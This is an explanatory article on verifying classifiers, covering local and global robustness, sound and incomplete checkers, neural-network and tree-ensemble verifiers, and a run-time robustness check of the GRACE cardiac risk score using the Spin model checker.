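# Verifying a classifier one prediction at a time: run-time checks, the ensembles built on them, and proof before deployment

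## What is the difference between verifying a classifier and verifying one prediction?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling a hospital patient "high risk" or "low risk". A two-class classifier usually computes a numerical score from the input's features, such as age and blood pressure, and then compares the score with a threshold. The inputs that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary between the two classes. Experts can write the scoring rule by hand, but more often a learning algorithm fits it to past examples. In that case, nobody has written down what the program should do with an input unlike those examples.

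Verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement, while validation means checking whether the requirement was the right one (Martins, 2020, *Verifiable Artificial Intelligence*, master's thesis, University of Coimbra). Testing runs the system on a finite list of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so it proves nothing about inputs outside the list. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) counts testing as a form of verification, though an incomplete one, alongside theorem proving and model checking (an automatic search through every state a system can reach). In work on classifiers, the word usually has the narrower meaning of a proof or an exhaustive search that covers every input in some stated set.

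Verifying a classifier and verifying one prediction differ in the size of the input set they cover. To verify a whole classifier, engineers must cover every input it might receive, and they finish the proof before deployment. Verifying one prediction covers only a small neighbourhood of the input that has just arrived, and the check runs while somebody waits for the answer.

### A toy classifier

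As a made-up example, suppose a risk score is the sum of two features, x₁ and x₂, each measured on a scale from 0 to 10. A patient who scores at or above the threshold of 10 counts as high risk, and everyone else counts as low risk. On a graph, the possible inputs fill a square, and the decision boundary is the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 10.

Patient A has the values (2, 3) and scores 5. Patient B has (5, 4.5) and scores 9.5. The classifier gives both the same label, low risk. Suppose each measurement could be off by up to 1. A's score could then be anything from 3 to 7, which is low risk throughout. B's could be anything from 7.5 to 11.5, and an error of half a point in each measurement, giving (5.5, 5), would change B's label to high risk.

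The property that A has and B lacks is local robustness. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at an input x if, for every input x′,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

The bars stand for some measure of distance, and ε is the largest change under consideration. The inputs x′ within ε of x make up its vicinity. In the toy case, ε is 1 and the distance is the larger of the differences in the two measurements, so each patient's vicinity is a square with sides of length 2. The definition compares the classifier's answer at x with its answers at nearby inputs and does not involve the patient's true condition.

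### From one input to all inputs

The obvious way to extend this to the whole classifier is to require it for every x, and so for all pairs of neighbouring inputs. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) defines that version and judges it too strong to be of practical use. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) states that no non-trivial classifier has the property, because some inputs always lie next to a decision boundary. In the toy case, the property fails for every score from 8 up to (but not including) 12, a band that covers 36% of the square. Shrinking ε to 0.1 cuts the band to about 4%, but only giving every patient the same answer would remove it entirely.

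So usable definitions of global robustness require less than robustness at every input. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, for example, requires it only at inputs that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, meaning that the winning class beats its nearest rival by at least a set margin. For the toy score, the requirement would cover only patients more than 2 points from the threshold, and the score is robust for all of them.

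Leino and colleagues instead let the classifier abstain, which means giving no class. They require that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes, and an abstention does not count as a different class. A toy classifier that meets this requirement would answer "low risk" for scores below 8, answer "high risk" for scores of 12 or more, and abstain in between. Any low-risk patient and any high-risk patient then differ by more than 4 points in score, and therefore by more than 2 in at least one measurement. This property covers all inputs, but checking each input as it arrives is enough to ensure it. Leino and colleagues likewise observe of their own networks that a globally robust model in operation is no different from an ordinary model plus a routine that releases only the predictions it can certify.

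The distinction between "local" and "global" does not exactly match the one between "run time" and "design time", because developers also check local robustness before deployment, one test input at a time. These checks estimate how often the property holds but don't guarantee that it will hold for the next patient. Developers rarely manage a full global proof. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools for local robustness scale to networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier global tools stopped at tens.

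### What a pass is worth

A checker takes a prediction and either passes it or does not. A pass certifies that the prediction is locally robust, but the certificate's reliability depends on the checker. A checker is sound if it never passes a prediction that isn't locally robust, and complete if it passes every prediction that is.

An exact check is easy for the toy score because a change of 1 in each measurement moves the score by at most 2. We can compare this check with two poorer ones. The "cautious" checker uses a loose bound and allows for a move of 3 points. The "one-at-a-time" checker changes x₁ and x₂ separately, never together.

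| Patient | Score | Locally robust? | Cautious checker | One-at-a-time checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 3) | 5 | yes | pass | pass |
| C (3.5, 4) | 7.5 | yes | fail | pass |
| D (4, 4.5) | 8.5 | no | fail | pass |
| B (5, 4.5) | 9.5 | no | fail | fail |

The cautious checker is sound but incomplete, because it refuses to certify C even though C qualifies. The one-at-a-time checker is complete but unsound. The certificate it gives D is false, because D reaches 10.5 when both measurements rise together. For a safety argument, a false certificate is much worse than an unnecessary refusal, which causes some inconvenience or takes up a doctor's time.

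Neural network verifiers often have three possible answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists as robustness proved, counterexample found, and inconclusive. A complete verifier that runs to the end always gives one of the first two, as the tool Marabou did in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), on networks with one layer of ten neurons. For larger networks, engineers tend to use checks that are sound and fast but incomplete, such as the certificate of Leino and colleagues. They first compute an upper limit on how quickly each class's score can change as the input changes. For a new input, they then assume that the leading class's score falls, and every rival's score rises, as much as the limit allows within ε. If the leading class still wins, this proves that no input within ε gets a different class. If it doesn't,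 the prediction may be fragile, or the limit may be too high.

When a prediction fails its check, the system can abstain and pass the case to a person. Martins connects this with the "fail silent" principle in car safety engineering, under which a component gives no output if it cannot confirm that the output is reliable. The system can instead run another model. A group of models that jointly produce one prediction is an ensemble. Many ensembles take a vote, so if three models predict high, high and low, the ensemble predicts high. A cascade instead runs its models in a fixed order and uses the first prediction that passes its check. If there are only two models, the second is the fallback classifier. It would classify patients B and D, while the toy score would still classify A and C.

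### Counting the mistakes

None of this yet measures how often a classifier is right. Suppose 10 of 100 patients will have a heart attack, and the classifier flags 35 of the 100 as high risk, including 8 of those 10.

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier flags: 8 of 10, or 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it leaves unflagged: 63 of 90, or 0.70.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 8 of 35, or about 0.23.
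- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity: 2 × 8 / (35 + 10), or about 0.36.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 71 of 100, or 0.71.

Accuracy is misleading when real cases are rare. A program that calls everybody low risk would have an accuracy of 0.90 here but a sensitivity of zero, because it would miss all ten heart attacks. F1 is lower than accuracy for such a program because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts. The Coimbra thesis describes F1 as a weighted average, which understates how much one low part reduces the score. Abstention can change all of these figures. For example, a classifier can be more accurate if it declines to classify the hard patients, so a figure for the patients it did classify means little without the number it declined.

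### Where the idea came from

Checking one answer at a time is older than the current interest in machine learning. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) helped found the field of program checking. *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007) sums up the field's principle as considering correctness input by input, whereas full verification considers the program as a whole. Program checking suited mathematical functions best because everyone agrees on what a correct answer is for them.

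Sampath Kannan later worked on the Monitoring and Checking project, which applied the idea to ordinary software from 1997 to 2002. Kannan, Kim and colleagues recall two motives in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*. Proving safety properties of a program in advance was difficult, and watching the program run seemed more practical but had no formal theory. They presented their tool for Java programs at the first workshop on run-time verification, in 2001.

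Leucker and Schallhart define run-time verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A model checker examines all possible runs, while a run-time monitor examines only the current one, which can take far less computation. In the standard formal setting (non-deterministic finite automata), checking all runs is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, while checking a single run is in a much easier class. A monitor also works on a program whose internals nobody can inspect, and it leaves time to react when something goes wrong. However, it reports only on what has already happened.

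Online model checking falls between the two. *Online Model Checking*, from a research group at Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH), describes a method in which a model checker periodically takes a running system's current state from sensors and searches everything that could happen in the near future. If each search's guarantee lasts until the next search finishes, the guarantees together cover the whole run. Medicine was an early application. The group published a case study on laser surgery of the windpipe in 2014, and Rinast's *An Online Model-Checking Framework for Timed Automata* (2015) developed the approach for medical systems.

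*Online Verification through Model Checking of Medical Critical Intelligent Systems*, a 2020 workshop paper from the Coimbra work by Martins, Barbosa and colleagues, applies a model checker at run time to a medical classifier, a score for the risk of death or heart attack. For each patient, the checker searches for a similar hypothetical patient who would get a different result. This is closer to online model checking than to classical monitoring, because the search covers inputs that nobody has observed. The search stays close to the patient's data, whereas the Hamburg method searches a short way ahead in time. The thesis of the same year adds an ensemble, in which a fallback classifier answers when the check fails.

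That last step had a precedent in the cascades of neural networks in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018), where each later network handles only the inputs that the earlier ones could not certify. All the networks in those cascades were trained to produce certificates, whereas the fallback in the Coimbra thesis can be any classifier and has no check of its own.

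Martins gives three reasons for checking instances at run time. Checking them in advance would require generating artificial patients who might never turn up, and for a complex model there are too many possible patients to generate. The third reason, on which the thesis concentrates, is that the user can act on the result. For example, a doctor who learns that a slightly different blood pressure would have changed the prediction can measure it again.

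### Stable, familiar, correct

A passed check establishes that the prediction is stable, meaning that small changes to the input would not alter it. The Coimbra system labels such predictions "Confident", which suggests that they are probably right, but the check does not establish that.

A robustness check does not test whether the input resembles the training data. Suppose every patient in the toy score's training data had measurements above 3. A new patient with measurements (1, 1) scores 2, far from the boundary, and easily passes a robustness check, even though no training data from that corner of the square supports the score. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) describes run-time monitors for this problem. Learned components generally have no specification to check against, so these monitors record the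 patterns that known data produce inside a network and compare each new input with that record.

A stable prediction can still be wrong. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes giving the same prediction across the vicinity from giving the correct label across it. Only the first can be checked when the prediction is made, because the second requires the true label, and a doctor assessing the risk of a heart attack in the coming month does not have it yet. In the data of Martins and colleagues, 384 of 460 patients passed the check and were labelled "Confident". The risk score was right for about 57% of them, compared with about 46% of those who failed. Passing the check was therefore some evidence that the score was right, but more than four in ten "Confident" predictions were wrong.

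## Why is it hard to prove a property of a whole classifier before deployment?

Global robustness in its plain form fails near any decision boundary. If a program labels a patient "high risk" when a single measurement, x, is 10 or more and "low risk" otherwise, the inputs 10 and 10 − ε get different labels for any ε > 0.

The same happens to any classifier that uses more than one class, provided its inputs vary continuously. Suppose we move from an input labelled "low risk" to one labelled "high risk" in steps no longer than ε. The label must change on at least one step, and the two ends of that step are neighbouring inputs with different classes. Better training can change where this happens, but such pairs will exist as long as the classifier uses more than one class.

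The argument relies on small steps, but a feature such as sex or ethnicity jumps from one value to another with nothing in between. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, describe two earlier verifiers that sort inputs into groups by such features and compare only inputs in the same group. These verifiers count any change of class within a group as a violation, so a risk score fails if a rise in blood pressure alone can move a patient from low risk to high.

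### Leaving out the uncertain inputs

A more general repair, mentioned earlier, is to require robustness only of confident predictions. A classification network computes a score zᵢ for each class i, and a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ).

The largest of these numbers is the network's confidence, conf(x). It tends to be low near a decision boundary, where two classes have almost equal scores. In the form that Athavale and colleagues proposed in 2024, the requirement applies only where confidence is above some threshold τ:

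‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ together imply F(x) = F(x′).

This is the asymmetric form, because only one of the two inputs has to be confident. A confident prediction may not change anywhere in its vicinity, even to an unconfident one. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues added a symmetric form, which applies only if conf(x′) > τ as well, so it requires only that two neighbouring confident predictions agree.

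Their 2026 paper uses a small example to show how the two forms differ. A network has one input x and two classes, with scores x and 0, so it chooses the first class whenever x is at least 0. Its confidence is above 0.75 when x is above about 1.1 or below about −1.1. Confident inputs of different classes are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric form holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric form fails because the network confidently puts an input of 1.1 in the first class but puts −0.4, which is exactly 1.5 away, in the second.

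The form an engineer needs depends on what the system does with low-confidence predictions. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels turns this into "cat" with 60%. If the system discards every prediction below 80%, it discards "cat", and the symmetric form with τ = 0.8 is enough. If the system acts on every prediction, the symmetric proof does not rule out this error.

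Both forms have a weakness at high thresholds. If no input in the stated range reaches confidence τ, the property holds only because it applies to no inputs.

### A counterexample needs two runs

To disprove local robustness at a known input x, a verifier needs to find one nearby input x′ that the network puts in a different class. The class at x is already known, so a single run of the network on x′ is enough to show a violation. For global robustness, neither input is fixed in advance, and any class is acceptable on its own, so a counterexample always consists of two runs. Computer scientists call this a 2-safety property.

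The standard way to check such a property is self-composition. The verifier combines two copies of the network into one larger network, with separate inputs x and x′. An ordinary verification tool can then search for a pair of inputs that violates the property. This search is harder because the combined network has twice as many inputs and neurons, and the tool has to cover the whole input range instead of one small neighbourhood.

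Athavale and colleagues did this in 2024 with the tool Marabou. Marabou handles only functions made of straight pieces, so they replaced the curved part of the softmax with 35 line segments and proved a limit on the resulting error. They tested four small networks trained on public data about credit, income, reoffending and law students. For the credit network, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. They proved the other three robust at every threshold above 0.5, within 50 seconds.

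That second result is less impressive than it looks. The income and law networks have only two classes, so the winning class always has a confidence of at least 0.5 and the threshold excludes hardly any inputs. The proof doesn't show whether a network passes such a test because its confidence changes very gradually near the boundary or because it gives nearly everybody the same answer.

### How a verifier bounds the output

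A verifier cannot test infinitely many inputs one by one, so it passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once and computes a range certain to contain every possible output. If everything in the range is acceptable, the property holds.

The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues shows the method on a network small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute

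h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the output is h₁ + h₂. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a very common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

The true range of the output is 0 to 2. The output is 2x₁ when x₁ is the larger input and x₁ + x₂ otherwise, and neither can exceed 2.

The crudest verifier bounds each neuron separately. It calculates that h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at most 1, which gives an upper bound of 3 on the output. But h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, so the two maxima never occur together.

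Zonotopes preserve some of these links. A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre and several independent movements away from it, each controlled by a number between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5b, where a and b are two such numbers. Addition and subtraction remain exact:

- x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b, which lies between 0 and 2.
- x₁ − x₂ = 0.5a − 0.5b, which lies between −1 and 1.

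The sum is never negative, so ReLU leaves it alone. The difference can have either sign, and ReLU bends at zero, which a zonotope cannot reproduce. The verifier therefore covers the bent line with a straight band, and adds a third number, c, for the position within the band. In the paper's version, h₂ becomes 0.5 + 0.25a − 0.25b + 0.5c. Adding h₁ gives

1.5 + 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5c,

which lies between 0 and 3. The computed range is half as wide again as the true one and, in this case, no better than the crude method's. Part of the excess comes from the paper's choice of band. A band half as wide still contains the whole of ReLU and brings the upper limit down to 2.5, but no straight band does better than that.

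The range is wider than the true one but never leaves out a possible output, so the verifier is sound. It is also incomplete: the network satisfies a requirement that its output never exceed 2.2, but a verifier that computes an upper limit of 2.5 or 3 cannot prove it.

Verifiers deal with this by cutting the problem into pieces. If x₂ lies in a strip of width w, even the crude method gives an upper limit of 2 + w, so five strips of width 0.2 are enough to prove the requirement. The number of pieces can grow quickly in a network with many inputs, since cutting each of 561 inputs in half would produce 2⁵⁶¹ pieces.

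### The number of cases

A verifier can also split the problem by neuron. For each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, it considers the two cases separately. Once every sign is fixed, the network is linear, so standard methods for linear equations give exact answers. However, n ReLUs can produce as many as 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample checks it quickly, but no known method finds a counterexample, or rules one out, quickly in every case. This result already applies to properties of a single run, such as local robustness. Using self-composition to check a property that compares two runs doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the worst-case number of cases.

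Verification usually takes less work than the worst case. The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits into two cases only after five repairs of the same neuron. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to settle the rest.

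Reluplex was tested on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Each proof took about 11 minutes. Checking another property on a single network took 50 hours, and the check of one more property ran out of time.

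Local robustness was quicker to prove, but the time depended heavily on the size of the vicinity. At one of the five inputs tested, a proof took 6 seconds for a vicinity of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. The researchers also introduced the side-by-side check for global robustness, but could complete it only on small networks.

### Following both runs together

Self-composition loses information if the verifier bounds each copy separately. Suppose both copies of the small network above receive the same input. Their outputs must be equal, but each copy has its own band for the bent neuron. Subtracting one copy's bounds from the other's shows only that the difference lies between −1 and 1.

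Athavale and colleagues avoid this in their 2026 tool, TwoSafe, by carrying a third zonotope through the network for the difference between the two runs. The starting point needs care, because the two inputs must be free to differ by up to ε and no more. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, they write

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c.

The shared number a moves both inputs together across the range, while b and c each shift one input slightly. The three numbers produce exactly the pairs of inputs that are at most 0.1 apart. When TwoSafe splits the problem, it splits the range of a, b or c, which leaves the pieces overlapping slightly. If it cut the input range in half instead, it would never examine a pair with one input on each side of the cut.

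According to the 2026 paper, the earlier method had handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handled a network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs, and a deeper one with six layers of 50 ReLUs each. Each attempt had a two-hour limit.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | τ | Asymmetric form | Symmetric form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification | 16 | 2 × 40 | 0.001 | 0.8 | out of time | proved, 58 s |
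| Particle classification | 16 | 2 × 40 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 2 s | proved, 5 s |
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 6 × 50 | 0.001 | 0.6 | out of time | proved, 6,914 s |
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 6 × 50 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1 s | proved, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
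| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | out of time | proved, 11 s |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, which recognises activities such as walking from wearable sensors, was among the easiest, and none of its proofs needed splitting. Its developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which makes verification easier. The collision-avoidance network has fewer ReLUs and only five inputs, but its symmetric proof at τ = 0.6 needed 168,798 splits and finished less than five minutes before the time limit.

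The proofs are also narrower than the word "global" suggests. Each input of the activity network runs from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 is only 0.5% of a sensor's range. For collision avoidance, the proofs cover only a box in which three of the five inputs vary by 0.08 or less. TwoSafe checked only the centres of its zonotopes, but it found no input in that box that reaches the required confidence. The collision-avoidance proofs may therefore hold only because they apply to no inputs.

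### Models that are easier to check

Ensembles of decision trees are hard to verify too. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. Checking local robustness for one tree is easy, because the verifier can list the leaves that nearby inputs can reach and check whether they all give the same class. But most practical systems combine many trees, and for these ensembles the problem is NP-complete, as it is for neural networks, as Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) recount in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*.

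An ensemble of trees is hard to verify because the changes that fool different trees can conflict. In one example, three trees vote on an input whose first feature is 11, and an attacker can change that feature by up to 2. Lowering it past 10 fools the first tree and raising it past 12 fools the second, but no allowed change fools the third. The attacker can therefore fool only one tree at a time, which is not enough to change the majority vote. A verifier has to consider the trees in combination to establish this, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of trees.

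Calzavara and colleagues respond by restricting the model, which they call verifiable learning. They train an ordinary ensemble and then prune it until any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the attacker's reach apart. In the example, thresholds of 12 and 17 could both stay, but 10 and 12 could not. An attacker can then use each feature against at most one tree, so attacks on different trees never conflict. The verifier finds the smallest change to the input that makes each tree misclassify it, sorts the trees by the size of that change, and checks whether the attacker can fool a majority without exceeding their reach. For m trees with N nodes in total, this takes time proportional to N + m log m, and it took seconds on ordinary hardware. The pruned ensembles lost some accuracy on unaltered data.

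*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, a 2024 sequel by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, extends the idea to boosted trees, which add up numerical scores instead of voting. Checking stays fast if the attacker can change every feature by up to a fixed amount. If the limit applies to the combined size of the changes, the problem is NP-hard even for the restricted trees, because the attacker must weigh how much of the limit each change uses against its effect on the total score. The paper's algorithms were still up to a hundred times faster than existing ones for standard boosted trees.

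All these tree results, hard and easy, concern local robustness at one given input. They greatly reduce the computation needed to check a prediction, but proving a property of the whole ensemble is a separate task. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) attempted this by going through all feasible combinations of paths through the trees. Their tool was practical for up to 25 trees of depth 20, on data with few features.

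Engineers can also settle for a probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes and try to prove each one entirely safe or entirely unsafe. They keep splitting the undecided boxes until the combined probability of those left undecided is negligible. This gives guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe output, but it requires knowing how the inputs are distributed. The method assumes the distribution is Gaussian (bell-shaped).

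### What the verification competition covers

Developers of neural network verifiers compare their tools each year at a competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 edition had 3,618 problems in 30 sets. The smallest network had about 100 parameters and the largest, an image classifier, had 138 million. Time limits averaged about two and a half minutes per problem.

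These sizes are far beyond anything in global verification, but they were reached on a different kind of problem. Ladner and colleagues give local robustness around one image as their example of a problem, and the set for the largest network contains only 18 problems. The competition's file format could not express a property that compares two runs of the same network until a new version came out in 2026. One of the first sets to use that version has 50 problems about monotonicity (described below) in the collision-avoidance networks. Athavale and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that global robustness still has no standard set of problems.

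A "proved" answer in the competition is also weaker than a checked proof. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the "proved" answer stands unless the tool reporting a violation produces a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Many verifiers also model the network with exact numbers, although it runs on rounded ones, so an input very close to a boundary can fall on either side depending on the software.

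The tools are changing quickly. Two developers created Vibecheck, which took second place, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. But Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem.

### What should the verifier prove?

The last difficulty is that a proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, and for most perception tasks nobody can write one. Faster verifiers would not help. A complete specification for a pedestrian detector would state, for every possible grid of pixels, whether it shows a pedestrian, and a rule that could do that would make the trained network unnecessary.

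Without such a rule, a verifier can check only stability, and a stable prediction can still be wrong. As Calzavara and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but useless.

Collision avoidance is a more favourable case because the inputs are a few physical quantities, and engineers can say what should happen in many situations. Even so, they can get the specification wrong. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The stated property turned out to be wrong, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, which made their behaviour acceptable.

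Engineers can often write down a partial requirement, such as the fairness requirement that changing only a person's sex or ethnicity should not change the outcome. Athavale and colleagues checked this in 2024 for confident predictions, allowing small differences in the other features. Their credit network passed for gender and age. Their network trained on reoffending data failed for ethnicity even at 99% confidence. It passed only above 99.9%, and that proof took nearly three hours.

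Security offers further examples, because defenders know which features an attacker can change cheaply. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, define several global properties for classifiers that detect spam and malicious websites:

- Monotonicity: raising a chosen feature, with all others equal, never lowers the suspicion score.
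- Stability: changing a chosen feature to any value moves the score by no more than a fixed amount.
- High confidence: if the classifier is, say, 98% sure that something is malicious, changing the cheap features alone cannot make it look harmless.

The high-confidence property inspired the confidence-based definition of global robustness. Monotonicity avoids the boundary problem in another way, by restricting the direction of a change rather than forbidding it. The one-measurement classifier at the start of this section is monotonic everywhere, including at its threshold.

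Chen and colleagues train classifiers to have these properties. One detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, which tend to run many background processes. In a simplified version, the verifier finds that a site with one process scores as more suspicious than an otherwise identical site with three. The training program adds a constraint that rules out this pair of scores, adjusts the classifier, and runs the verifier again, repeating these steps until no counterexample remains. A classifier for spam accounts on Twitter, trained to satisfy five properties at once, had a detection rate 5.4% lower than an unrestricted model's and a false-alarm rate 0.1% higher. Those rates still have to be measured on labelled test data, because a classifier that called every account harmless would satisfy all three properties listed above.

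## How is a single prediction verified at run time?

The Coimbra project tested its run-time check on the GRACE score, a classifier that hospital staff can work out on paper. The score estimates the risk to a patient who arrives with an acute coronary syndrome, an emergency in which the heart suddenly gets too little blood. GRACE stands for Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events, the international patient register behind the score. *Prediction of risk of death and myocardial infarction in the six months* (2006) describes a version for six-month risk, built by regression in a study of 43,810 patients from 94 hospitals in 14 countries.

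GRACE uses eight facts recorded at admission. Four are measurements: age, heart rate, systolic blood pressure and creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly). The other four are categories: the Killip class (a four-step grading of heart failure), whether the patient's heart had stopped, whether the heart tracing shows a change called ST-segment deviation, and whether blood tests show markers of heart damage. A table assigns points to each fact, and the score is the total. In the version printed in *Machine learning models' assessment* (Sousa, Paredes and colleagues, 2024), totals run from 2 to 383.

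Several versions of the GRACE table are in use. *GRACE scores or high-sensitivity troponin for timing of coronary angiography* calculates five GRACE scores that differ in version, outcome or period covered. The Coimbra thesis gives 15 points to patients in their forties and 29 to those in their fifties, while Sousa and colleagues give 18 and 36. The cut-off for high risk also varies. In the UK trial described in *Evaluation of the impact of the GRACE risk score on the management*, staff add up the points with pen and paper and count 141 or more as high risk, while the thesis uses 145. A proof about one table and cut-off therefore doesn't apply to another.

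The label affects treatment. According to Martins, drugs and invasive treatment such as surgery work about equally well for patients at low or intermediate risk, so the choice can depend on cost. For patients at high risk, doctors prefer invasive treatment.

The test data came from 460 patients admitted to Santa Cruz Hospital in Portugal between March 1999 and July 2001. The outcome was death or a heart attack within 30 days, which occurred in 33 patients. The project therefore tested a six-month score against a one-month outcome. None of the patients arrived with a stopped heart, so one of the eight factors never varied.

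### From Python to Promela

Martins first wrote GRACE as a Python function, a chain of conditions that adds points and returns "high risk" if the total reaches 145. The model checker, an open-source tool named Spin, cannot read Python. It reads Promela, a language for describing systems to be checked, so Martins translated the function by hand. For each new patient, the check then works as follows:

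1. The Python function labels the patient.
2. The system passes the patient's data and the label to the Promela version.
3. A `select` command gives Spin a range for each measurement, such as ages 44 to 52 for a patient of 48.
4. Spin runs the scoring rules on every combination of values in those ranges. For each one, an `assert` statement requires the label to match the patient's own.
5. If every label matches, the system reports "Confident". Otherwise Spin produces a combination that gets the other label.

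That combination is the counterexample. It describes a "synthetic patient", who resembles the real one but whom GRACE classifies differently.

Translating by hand risks errors that Spin can't catch, because Spin checks the Promela copy and the hospital runs the Python original. If Martins had mistyped the points for one age band, Spin would have verified a different score from the one the hospital uses. Another check in the thesis partly guards against this. Martins ran Spin on each of the 460 patients with all ranges set to zero, to look for patients who could receive two different labels, and found none. Since the expected labels came from Python, this also showed that the two programs agree on those patients. Martins and colleagues suggest automating part of the translation.

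### The box around a patient

The vicinity is a box covering the patient's age ± 4 years, heart rate ± 5 beats per minute, blood pressure ± 3 mm Hg and creatinine ± 0.1 mg/dL. With creatinine in steps of 0.1, the box contains 9 × 11 × 7 × 3 = 2,079 combinations, including the real patient.

Suppose a 48-year-old patient's other factors add up to 125 points throughout the box, so that only age can change the score. At 48, age adds 15 points, for a total of 140, which is low risk. But the box covers ages 44 to 52, and from 50 onwards age adds 29 points. The total is then 154, which is high risk, so the prediction fails the check.

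A patient of 45 with the same 125 points also scores 140. This patient's age range, 41 to 49, stays within the 15-point band, so the prediction passes. Both patients have the same label and are 5 points below the threshold, but the check returns "Not confident" for the first and "Confident" for the second only because the first is closer to 50. A simpler rule, such as distrusting every score within 10 points of 145, would have treated them alike.

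The range of 4 years for age makes sense only as a judgement that patients of 48 and 50 are similar enough to deserve the same label, because these patients' ages are known with certainty. For heart rate, blood pressure and creatinine, the range can also account for slightly inaccurate readings.

Martins keeps the four categorical factors fixed, arguing that patients who differ in one of them, such as whether their heart has stopped, are too different medically to count as neighbours. But people can also record a category wrongly, and such an error can change the score more than any of the four ranges in the box. In Sousa and colleagues' table, moving from Killip class I to II adds 21 points and ST-segment deviation adds 30, while the largest jump that any of the ranges can cause is 19. A "confident" result therefore depends on staff having recorded all four categories correctly. If a score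 had only categorical factors, the box would contain only the patient, and every prediction would pass.

### The same check by addition

GRACE does not need a model checker for any of this. Write pᵢ(xᵢ) for the points that factor i earns at the value xᵢ. The score is a plain sum:

S(x) = p₁(x₁) + p₂(x₂) + … + p₈(x₈).

Each factor can move within its own range whatever the others do. The highest score in the box is therefore the sum of the highest points that each factor can earn in its range:

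max S = max p₁ + max p₂ + … + max p₈.

The lowest score is the sum of the lowest points. A low-risk label passes if the highest score is below 145, and a high-risk label passes if the lowest score is at least 145.

This rule is sound because no patient in the box can score more than the maximum or less than the minimum. It is also complete because the patient with the highest-scoring value of every factor is in the box. If the maximum reaches 145, that patient is a counterexample to a low-risk label. The same argument applies to the minimum and a high-risk label.

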